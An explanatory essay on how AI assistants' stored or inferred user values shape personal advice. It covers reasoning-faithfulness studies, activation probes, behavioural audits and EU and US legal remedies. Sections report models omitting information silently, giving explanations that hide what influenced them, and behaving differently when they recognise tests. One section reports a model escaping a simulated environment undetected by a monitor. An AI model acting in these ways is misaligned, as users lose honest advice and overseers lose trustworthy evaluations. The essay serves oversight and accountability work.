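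These results don't contradict Young's, because he tested whether the reasoning mentions a known influence, while AISI tested how much a model can do without written reasoning. Written reasoning is most informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. Job advice doesn't meet that condition, since even a fairly weak model can write "stay" without any steps. The woman therefore loses less from this trend than someone monitoring an AI system that does complex research, but only because the reasoning was already weaker evidence in her case.

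AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use, without such an instruction, but a company could give one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's personalisation method already tells the model not to name the user's values in its answer, and a more capable model would probably follow a similar rule about its reasoning.

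### Unmentioned influences in realistic decisions

Planted hints are artificial, so *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested features of an application that might affect the decision. For each feature, the model then wrote two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The researchers counted a feature as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

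Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would find it satisfactory.

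The 12.4% is not a typical rate, because the method discards every influence that the reasoning cites more often than the threshold. In the published results, 83% of the combinations of model and feature that didn't count as unmentioned influences were excluded because the reasoning had cited the feature. Written reasoning mentions many of the things that affect a decision, but a reader can't tell from the text when it has left one out.

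### Tests on personalised answers

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest to testing the woman's situation. Cahyono gave five inexpensive models 100 questions about everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. He kept each question and the relevant facts about the user the same, and changed only the rest of the assistant's memory. Two other models then checked whether each answer contained the information the user needed, and whether it gave any sign that something was missing.

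Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory made every model leave out critical information more often. The share of incomplete answers was 4% to 16% without the line and 12% to 64% with it. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing.

Cahyono also had another language model read the reasoning behind answers when the memory described the user as anxious and bad with numbers. The middle columns below show what happened when the memory added a preference for short answers. The last column gives the range with and without that addition:

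| Model | Incomplete, neutral memory | Incomplete, anxious user who likes short answers | Incomplete with no sign of it | Reasoning decides to omit something because of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 56% | 49% | 37–46% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 34% | 20% | about 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 25% | 20% | 61–78% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% | 11–33% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 13% | 11% | about 1% |

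DeepSeek often stated in its reasoning that it would leave something out for the user's sake, but it didn't tell the user this in most of its incomplete answers. GLM and Luna left out more because of the memory and almost never gave it as a reason. This may be partly because they show little of their reasoning. GLM's had a median length of 11 words, and Luna provides only a summary.

In 20 of the questions, the best choice depended on the user's priorities. With neutral memory, the models recommended an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. The saved preference for short answers raised this rate to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek, while Luna's was 3%. A remark the woman once made about long answers could therefore affect whether she hears the case for going abroad, and she would have no reason to suspect the connection.

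The answers left out information mostly because they were shorter. Across the five models, the memory lines made answers 14 points more likely to be incomplete, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length.

He also tried two remedies with a user who was anxious, preferred short answers and had asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was to tell the model to keep essential information and mention anything it left out. This cut unannounced gaps to between 2% and 8% of answers, but 58% of Gemini's answers were still incomplete, compared with 68% before. The second remedy worked better. The model listed the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then wrote the short answer around them. This reduced Gemini's incomplete answers to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%. An assistant could do the same for the woman by setting out the main considerations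 before it looks at her values.

The study measured what answers contained and didn't test whether people made worse decisions. Models wrote and checked the questions, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects. The two judging models often disagreed about whether an answer signalled a gap. Cahyono counted a gap as unannounced only if neither judge saw a signal, so the true figures for unannounced gaps may be higher.

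An explanation can also mention a profile that did nothing useful. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a basic question about GDP with "Given your background as a retired police officer". Counting how often an assistant mentions the profile therefore doesn't measure how much the profile affects its answers. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests personalisation by comparing answers written with and without memory, and passes an answer that a preference has shaped even if the answer never mentions the preference. Training a model to do well on such a test doesn't reward it for telling users what shaped its answers.

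Asking a model to check its own claims is only a partial solution. *The Personalization Mirage* gave 12 models three facts about a person and had them write personal material, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. A separate model judged that 35% to 49% of their claims about the person lacked support. When the models reviewed their own claims, Qwen3-8B, a small model, flagged 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 48.7%. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have made more of them, though 12 models provide only weak evidence of this pattern. Within a single model, the reviews were moderately good at ranking claims by how well supported they were. A company could use these self-reviews to filter out weak claims, but they are a poor basis for choosing between assistants.

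### Asking the same question with and without one entry

Since stated reasons can omit a cause, a test that doesn't rely on them is useful. A tester asks the same question many times with one profile entry in place and many times without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares the advice.

Suppose a tester does this with the woman's question and her entry for tradition. In this invented example, the assistant advises her to stay in 70 of 100 runs with the entry and 45 of 100 without it, a difference of 25 points. The standard error shows how much this difference would vary by chance if the tester repeated the experiment:

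√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) = 0.068, or about 7 points

The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the result, so between about 12 and 38 points. The entry clearly matters.

The tester can then count how many explanations mention tradition. If the entry changed the advice in about 25 of every 100 runs, faithful explanations would mention tradition in at least that many. If only 6 do, the explanations are leaving out a cause, because 6 is below even the bottom of the likely range.

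The same test can also expose false reasons. If the assistant gives the Sunday visits as the deciding factor, the tester removes every mention of them and asks again. If the advice stays the same, the visits probably weren't the deciding factor. *Position* describes a test of this kind, which changes the factors the model identified as decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies.

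The tester should replace the entry with an irrelevant one instead of just deleting it, because any additional text can affect an answer. In Cahyono's study, adding three irrelevant lines to Gemini's memory raised its share of incomplete answers from 16% to 28%. The tester also has to remove related information, such as old chats about the holidays, or replacing the entry may seem to make no difference.

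Testing many values produces false alarms. If none of the 19 values had any effect and the tester accepted a 5% risk of error on each, about one would still appear to matter. A simple correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. For 19 values, this lowers the accepted risk to 0.26% each, and the 25-point difference easily meets that stricter threshold.

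Small effects take many runs to detect. With 100 runs of each kind, an effect of 3.7 points, like the one for religion in the loan decisions, would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 2,200 runs of each kind. A company can do that for common types of question, but not for every question that every user asks.

The woman can't do the test properly herself. If she asked once with the entry and once without it, she would get "stay" with the entry and "go" without it 39% of the time (0.70 × 0.55), the reverse 14% of the time, and the same advice twice in the remaining cases.

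The test also doesn't show whether the entry should matter, since she may want the assistant to consider tradition. And because the test measures an average, it can't establish that the entry caused the particular answer she received.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who deals with a user's AI agent can infer private information from its choices across several ordinary tasks, even if the stored profile stays hidden. Auditors could use the same approach, but so could the woman's future employer if her assistant negotiates the contract.

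### Reading the model's picture of the user

With memory off, there is no entry to remove, but the model can still infer a user's values in each chat. If the woman describes her dilemma in a temporary chat, the model has everything she typed about her mother. Its internal user model is what its activations encode about the woman during the conversation.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found such a model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. At each layer, LLaMa2Chat represents a piece of text as 5,120 numbers. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate one fact from these numbers:

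p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of 5,120 numbers and θ is a list of learned weights. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. One probe might estimate whether the user is an older adult, and another whether they went to college.

To train the probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose traits were known, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations, playing users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They ended each conversation with the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at that point.

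A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations to see whether the answers changed. They pushed the activations in the direction of one kind of user or its opposite while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 then had to identify which answer was for which user. The best results were:

| Attribute | Probe correct on artificial conversations | GPT-4 identified the intended user |
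|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Social class | 97% | 97% |

Some of the changes were troubling. When someone asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### What users made of the dashboard

Chen and colleagues showed the probes' estimates beside the chat and let users change them. They invited 19 people, mostly students and researchers, to ask for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. This was well below the accuracy on artificial conversations, perhaps because a model playing an older woman gives more clues than a real older woman does. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right 70.4% of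 the time for men and 58.6% for women.

The participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to control them (6.0). Some were surprised that the chatbot had any picture of them. Five found it uncomfortable to see, and seven worried about privacy. One said that if the chatbot was going to have a picture of her anyway, she preferred one she could see and correct.

Nearly half of the users used the dashboard's controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after he lowered the social class setting. Three got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who also got better answers that way said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match who she was. By exposing these biases, the dashboard justifiably lowered some users' trust in the chatbot.

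A dashboard can accurately show a model's estimate of a user even when that estimate is wrong. One man's dashboard listed him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The dashboard correctly showed why he was getting this advice. Comparing a values dashboard with people's questionnaires would therefore test how accurately the model estimates their values, not whether the dashboard shows what the model is using.

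A dashboard for values would be harder to build than one for age and education, which have right answers. The best available labels for values are questionnaire scores, which are imperfect. Probes trained on conversations with artificial "traditional" users would probably learn a stereotype of tradition. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found directions in a model's activations that make its answers express a value, but the direction that makes a model express tradition may differ from the one that represents the user as caring about it. Researchers could test a candidate for the second kind of direction by moving the activations along it and checking whether the advice changes as it would for a more traditional user.

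The dashboard study also covered only one model, which is now old. It assumed that the four attributes were independent, but changing someone's apparent class may also change their apparent education.

### What newer tools can read, and how they err

Newer tools are designed to put a model's internal processing into words. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate what happens in each layer as the model writes each part of its reasoning. They then train a classifier to flag unfaithful reasoning from the pattern in these translations, and report that the method also works on other datasets and model types. A tool like this might show that the idea of "mother" was active when the model chose "stay", even though its written reasons mentioned only salary.

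Anthropic already uses internal readings in its safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test conversation, and a judge model scores how much a given internal state affected the model's behavior. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. This goes further than the dashboard, which could only show that the model had classified the user in some way.

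All of these readings can go wrong. A probe finds only what it was trained to look for, so a dashboard of four attributes would miss a fifth that decided the answer. A probe can also find information that plays no part in the answer. Tools that describe a model's activations in words may, like the model's own explanations, be plausible but unfaithful. When one model interprets the readings and another scores them, their mistakes can add up. Changing the activations and checking the effect on the answer helps with all of these problems, but a large change can also produce behaviour that would never occur in normal use.

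### Models that recognise tests

Any test of behaviour relies on the model acting the same way when nobody is testing it, and this is becoming less safe to assume. In AISI's December tests, models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

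The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit conversations, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

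If a model recognises an audit of personalised advice, it might give a balanced answer whether or not the user's profile includes the entry for tradition. The two answers would then differ less, and the assistant would appear to ignore the profile. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the model might just be more careful when a question looks like a test.

Models may find it harder to recognize a test when it consists of questions about personal advice. To test whether a model will misuse a computer system, researchers have to build a simulated one, which may look artificial. A real request for advice is only a few paragraphs of text. With users' permission, a company could rerun real conversations with only one entry changed, which would give the model few clues that it was being tested. The company could also use readings of the model's internal activity to identify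 runs in which it seemed to suspect a test, then check whether the entry had a different effect in those runs.

### What explanations are still good for

One view is that explanations are becoming less useful as evidence. Models can do more reasoning without writing it down and are getting better at leaving things out on request, and their written reasoning most often omits the kinds of influence that a profile has. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines several ways AI oversight could degrade. For personal advice, this view seems right in one respect, since an explanation that doesn't mention tradition is very weak evidence that tradition played no part.

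The opposing view is that society can do without faithful explanations if it tests a model's behaviour and supplements the tests with partial readings of the model's activations. People trust many medicines because of trials, before anyone fully understands how the medicines work. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without an entry works however complicated the model is, and would have detected the influences that the written reasoning omitted in the studies by Cahyono and by Arcuschin and colleagues.

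Behavioural tests are also getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of AISI's weakest simulated test environment without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor's task was also very different from checking advice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's behaviour will stay easy to judge once its reasoning becomes hard to judge.

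The second view is more convincing for a company's product as a whole than for one person's question. A company can establish that tradition shifts its product's advice by 25 points on average and compare that with what it promised. The woman wants to know why the product told her to stay. She can't learn that from an average or a dashboard of four attributes, but an explanation at least gives her something to dispute. If it includes the false claim that her mother lives alone, she can correct the mistake whether or not it affected the advice.

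Explanations are therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If an assistant writes in its reasoning that it is withholding details because the user is anxious, someone should investigate. DeepSeek's reasoning gave good cause to do so. A claim that the profile had no effect needs to be tested. An assistant can also log which profile entries the software gave the model for each answer. The log doesn't show which entries affected the answer, but it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, and a tester can use it to choose which entries to remove first. At present, the company decides whether to keep that log and who may see it.

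## Legal duties and independent checks

A log of the profile entries used for each answer would be good evidence, and the law can sometimes force a company to hand over such records. Suppose the assistant has stored this entry about the woman considering a job abroad: "puts tradition before independence". She never said this; a model inferred it from details about her Sundays and holiday cooking, and the entry now tilts the assistant's advice towards staying. Her legal options depend on where she lives and on whether the law treats a guess about her values the same way as a fact such as her address.

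### What European data protection law gives her

If she lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. It covers any information about an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a dispute over an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, so the line is her personal data even if it is wrong. The company normally has a month to answer a request about it.

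| Right | What she can ask for | Difficulty with an inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the line, its purpose, who receives it and how long the company will keep it | Nothing to copy if the model never stored the inference |
| Correction (Article 16) | A changed line, or her own statement added to it | She and the company may disagree about what is accurate |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for instance after she withdraws consent | The messages behind the line may survive and produce it again |
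| Restriction (Article 18) | A pause in using the line while the company checks a disputed claim | The pause ends when the check does |
| Portability (Article 20) | A machine-readable copy of the data she provided | EU regulators' guidance excludes inferences |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to its use | The right is absolute only for direct marketing |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Human review of a decision with serious effects | Advice may not count as a decision |

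The right to restriction works well for doubtful inferences, because a user can stop the company from using one for a while by disputing it, without having to prove it wrong. The right to portability is little help, because she can take her chats to a rival assistant but not the first assistant's conclusions, and the rival may draw the same wrong conclusion from the same chats.

Her mother also has these rights over anything the assistant recorded about her. But the GDPR doesn't allow a copy of someone's data to harm the rights of others, so the company would have good grounds for withholding her daughter's conversations.

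These rights may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the new AI rules are one part of a wide package of amendments to EU digital law, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part would amend the GDPR.

### When a value reveals a belief

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or health. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, and for an assistant the obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. A memory setting that was already on when the user opened an account doesn't count as explicit consent.

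Whether the line about tradition falls into this category depends largely on case C-184/20 (2022), in which the Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that publishing the names amounted to processing sensitive data, because a reader can deduce sexual orientation from a partner's name. Data that reveal something sensitive indirectly therefore get the same protection as data that reveal it directly.

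The same reasoning covers the woman's messages about cooking for a religious holiday, since anyone can deduce the family's religion from them. It is less clear that this reasoning covers the line itself. In Schwartz's theory, tradition includes family and cultural customs as well as religious ones, and a person can score high on it without believing in anything supernatural. The line clearly reveals religion when its supporting messages are attached, but it may not without them. A company could therefore have a legal reason to delete the evidence that would help her check the inference. Treating the line as being as sensitive as the messages it came from would remove this bad incentive.

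A broad reading of the ruling also has a drawback. A year of someone's chats almost certainly contains something that could let a reader deduce their health, politics or religion. If a company needs explicit consent for all of it, most users will just tick one more box before they start. The requirement protects users better if the company has to ask separately about inferring their values and lets them refuse without losing the assistant.

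### The right to an explanation

In case C-203/22 (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know the reasons for the result. The Court of Justice held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula isn't enough, because hardly anyone could use it. The company could instead tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

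This is close to the test of asking an assistant the same question with and without one profile entry. It also sets a higher standard than assistants' own explanations meet, because the law requires an accurate account of what the company did, not just a plausible one.

This right mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court has read "decision" broadly, holding in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If an employer's software scored the woman on her values and the employer followed the score, she would have a strong claim to an explanation. The right protects her much less when her own assistant advises her to stay, because she makes the decision herself and the company can argue that there was no automated decision.

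### Where rights written for records fit poorly

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the right to correction assumes that someone can establish the truth. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, give an example where this is easy. A user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic. A doctor could check whether the user still has the allergy, but no medical test can establish whether someone values tradition.

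The company could argue that the line is accurate as a record of what its model inferred. *Nowak* gives this argument some support, because the Court held there that a candidate can't use the right to correction to fix wrong answers after the exam. But the Court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, and an exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day. The woman's profile is meant to help the assistant advise her according to her values. A line that she rejects on reflection serves that purpose badly, even if it faithfully records what the model inferred, so her own statement should normally prevail. If the company doesn't accept this, she can at least ask it to add her statement to the line.

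The right of erasure can cover saved memory, which, as Loomba and Leong note, is usually kept in searchable storage. Erasure is harder if the company has trained a model on a user's chats, because there may be nothing to look up in the model's weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data in the legal sense. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was more cautious later that year, saying that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each one. Blocking certain outputs is much cheaper than retraining, but it doesn't functionally delete the information, which may still affect the model's advice.

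While answering a user, a model may infer that tradition matters to her, give that weight in its answer, and keep no record of the inference. The GDPR still applies, since using personal data for even two seconds is processing. But if she makes an access request days later, she will receive only the conversation. A duty to record the values behind an answer would let her request them, though it would also create a permanent record of what would otherwise have disappeared. The duty should therefore apply only when the system deliberately selects values to steer an answer, and the record should expire quickly.

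Rules about a company's conduct avoid this problem because they don't depend on a stored record. The EU's AI Act includes some rules of this kind.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its parts take effect in stages, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the dates:

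| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
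| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The delay to the high-risk rules matters to the woman if an employer uses AI to assess her. It makes little difference to her own assistant, because advising someone about their life isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The two articles relevant to the assistant are already in force.

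Article 50 requires the company to tell the woman that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows, but not that the AI has a view of her values. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first conversation is enough in most cases, though a line in the terms and conditions doesn't count. The Commission expects repeated reminders where people may become attached to an AI companion, or where a misled user could come to harm, as with financial or health advice. If the woman's assistant negotiates with the foreign employer, Article 50 also requires it to disclose that it is an AI and that it acts for her.

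The article also requires a notice when a system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This rule would cover an assistant that detected strain in a user's voice, but not one that detected the same strain in typed words. Similarly, Article 5 bans systems that infer someone's religious or philosophical beliefs from biometric data, but not systems that infer them from text. Yet a month of conversation probably contains much better evidence of a person's beliefs than a photograph does.

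### When tailored advice becomes illegal manipulation

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for this ban to apply. Somebody must sell, provide or use the system. The system must use one of these techniques. The technique must seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. And that choice must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

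Imagine again that a recruiter pays the assistant's owner. The assistant tells the woman that the foreign salary will protect her family, but leaves out that the contract ends after six months. The first condition plainly holds, and the second probably does too, because the Commission counts misleading information as deceptive and gives highly persuasive messages based on someone's personal data as an example of manipulation. It also mentions misdirection, drawing attention to one thing so that a person misses another. The third condition holds if she would have refused a six-month contract. The fourth depends on what happens next. Losing a permanent job and a home might well be significant harm, but six disappointing, well-paid months might not be.

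The ban almost certainly doesn't apply in the more ordinary case, where one wrong profile entry tilts sensible advice towards staying. The advice contains no false statements, the effect on any one person is modest, and the harm is hard to name. The Commission also wants regulators to read the bans narrowly, because companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

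The ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people from its training data or by gaming human feedback, even if the company didn't intend it to. It doesn't cover merely incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that made-up information falls outside the ban if the provider warned users that it could occur. It also notes that "significant harm" is narrower than the "significant effect" that triggers the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. For instance, political targeting could affect a citizen significantly without doing significant harm.

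Ordinary consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, and no one has to prove that it did. Hidden payments from a recruiter fit that law better than they fit the AI Act. The average-consumer test is the law's weak point, because a message written to appeal to one woman's sense of duty to her mother might not move an average person. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the test helps when a system writes for individuals.

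### The United States

California's privacy law deals with inferences more directly than the GDPR does. It counts them as personal information when a business draws them to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes or psychological trends. Loomba and Leong point out that the law can therefore cover an assistant's guesses about people as fully as their own statements. California's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that people can request inferences a business generated internally, although the business may keep its method secret. If the woman lived in California, she could request the line about tradition and dispute it under the law's right to correct.

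The right to deletion is weaker because it covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer. She can have her messages about the holidays deleted, but a company could argue that it may keep the conclusion it drew from them because it didn't collect that conclusion from her. California, like the GDPR, treats religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive, but she has to ask the company to limit their use, whereas the GDPR forbids using them unless an exception applies.

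California law is clearer than European law on model weights. Since 2025, it has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. Deletion orders can also extend to models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator, made the photo app Everalbum delete the algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

The newer state laws on companion chatbots deal with other dangers. New York's, in force since November 2025, and California's, in force since January 2026, both require a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts and contain rules on reminding people that they are talking to a machine. New York's definition of a companion includes keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the relationship, but the law doesn't limit what the product remembers or infers. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), from a Virginia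 legislative commission, is also about companionship, minors, and emotional and relational harm.

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. *Designing Loyalty*, a 2026 policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says the replacement is mostly about transparency and narrows people's rights. The brief also reviews the FTC's recent cases against AI companies and finds that they concerned exaggerated marketing, such as claims about a "robot lawyer" that couldn't do a lawyer's work. None of them involved an assistant that used its close knowledge of users against them. Genasci Smith, Wu and King think the FTC could use its power over unfair practices in such a case, as it has against manipulative website design, but it's unclear whether it will.

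### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to borrow from the law on lawyers, doctors and trustees, who must put a client's interests before their own. The companies that develop and run AI agents would owe the same duty to users. The software itself couldn't owe it, because it has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. The proposal has four parts:

- The company discloses commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
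- It doesn't steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- It uses what it learns during a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to more.
- It gets the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The second part would settle the recruiter's case without any argument about how manipulative the advice was. The third part can be breached without causing a loss. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing, and the brief applies this standard to an agent's data. A company that used the woman's unhappiness at work to sell advertising would therefore be in breach before anyone showed her an advertisement.

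According to the brief, disclosure alone wouldn't be enough because a user can't see the options an agent rejected. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues supports this point, since labels and a warning barely reduced sales of sponsored books.

However, the proposed duty applies only when an agent acts for the user with delegated authority, and it would start in healthcare and finance. It might eventually cover the assistant negotiating the woman's contract, but not advising her on whether to take the job, though the advice may matter more to her. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would hold conversational agents in general to a fiduciary standard. That suits her situation better, but the standard would be much harder to define. It would apply even to recipes and holiday tips, and courts would have to decide what her best interests are when she isn't sure herself.

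Others object that the idea gives companies conflicting duties. Discussing a similar proposal for social media in 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that directors who owe loyalty to shareholders can't also owe it to users whose attention they sell. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that hospitals and banks already manage such conflicts, and that the duty to the patient or client sometimes overrides the duty to shareholders. This is a fair answer for a company funded by subscriptions, but it is less convincing for one that depends on advertising, because the conflict is then part of the product and not limited to an occasional deal.

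A duty of loyalty could also increase profiling. An assistant that must act in the woman's best interests could justify finding out everything about those interests, including what her mother is likely to say and how to persuade her. The mother is not a client, so the duty would not protect her. A duty of loyalty therefore needs to be paired with limits on data, and the brief calls for a federal privacy law that would restrict agents to the information a task requires.

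The closest attempt in Congress is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of June 2026, which was still a discussion draft in August. It would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

Some organisations are acting before a law requires them to. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes discussions, building partly on a voluntary pledge for companies, about rewarding loyal agents through the market. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, treats loyalty as something to observe in an agent's behaviour and compare with contractual commitments. Such tests turn a pledge from mere advertising into a reason for buyers to choose one product over another and something a court can enforce.

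### What outsiders can check

All these duties depend on someone finding out when a company breaks them, and the available methods find different things:

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files that users request and donate | What a company recorded about real people, and when | Anything the file leaves out, and any effect on advice |
| Invented accounts | Facts that survive deletion or don't appear in the settings | Whether a value was stored or freshly inferred |
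| Company reports | Internal test results, and promises that others can check | Whatever the company prefers not to publish |
| Inspection by a regulator | Hidden instructions, logs and contracts with advertisers | Problems that nobody has thought to look for |

The study of ChatGPT's memory by Dash and colleagues shows that the right of access can support independent research as well as help individuals. With donated files, the researchers could check OpenAI's stated policy on sensitive information against real records without any company's agreement. The 80 participants, 58 of them men, volunteered through a recruitment site and were fairly heavy users, since they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use to take part. A bigger weakness is that the company decides what the file contains. The researchers could identify the memories only because ChatGPT's export happened to include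 calls to the memory tool, and OpenAI could end this kind of research by changing the export without notice.

Audits that use invented accounts don't depend on the company's own record, and the auditor knows exactly what was entered. But they are laborious. Jarin and colleagues needed about 3,800 conversations and 400 hours over two months to test five assistants with two invented people, and had to work around defences against automated use. By the time such an audit appears, the product may have changed. An advertiser's influence would also be hard to find, because an auditor whose invented user gets biased job advice can't see who paid for it.

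The two methods would be stronger together. A researcher could fill an account with unusual details, question the assistant about them, and then download the account's official data file. If the assistant's answers included information missing from the file, the company would have given an incomplete answer to an access request, which a data protection authority can act on.

Company reports create legal obligations, even when they are self-serving. In the United States, a false statement about how a product handles data can count as a deceptive practice, which the FTC can act against without a special law on AI memory. This liability gives companies a reason to promise little, so regulators should specify what a report must contain. For value profiles, the useful figures would be how often inferences match users' own answers, how much a profile changes advice, and how often deleted information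 reappears.

Only a regulator can require a company to let it inspect an AI system. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office is the sole supervisor of most assistants whose maker also built the underlying model. It can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and preserve documents. It can also inspect the company's offices and appoint independent experts. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. National authorities normally still supervise products built on another company's model. They can ask the AI Office to look into a case the Office controls, and it must reply within four months.

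The AI Office may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Act doesn't require a company to reveal a value profile, so inspectors could find the line about tradition, see how it shapes the advice, and still have no rule to apply. National data protection authorities can also demand access to data and premises, and they can enforce the GDPR's rules on accuracy, fairness and sensitive data. A complaint to one of them is therefore the more promising route for the woman.

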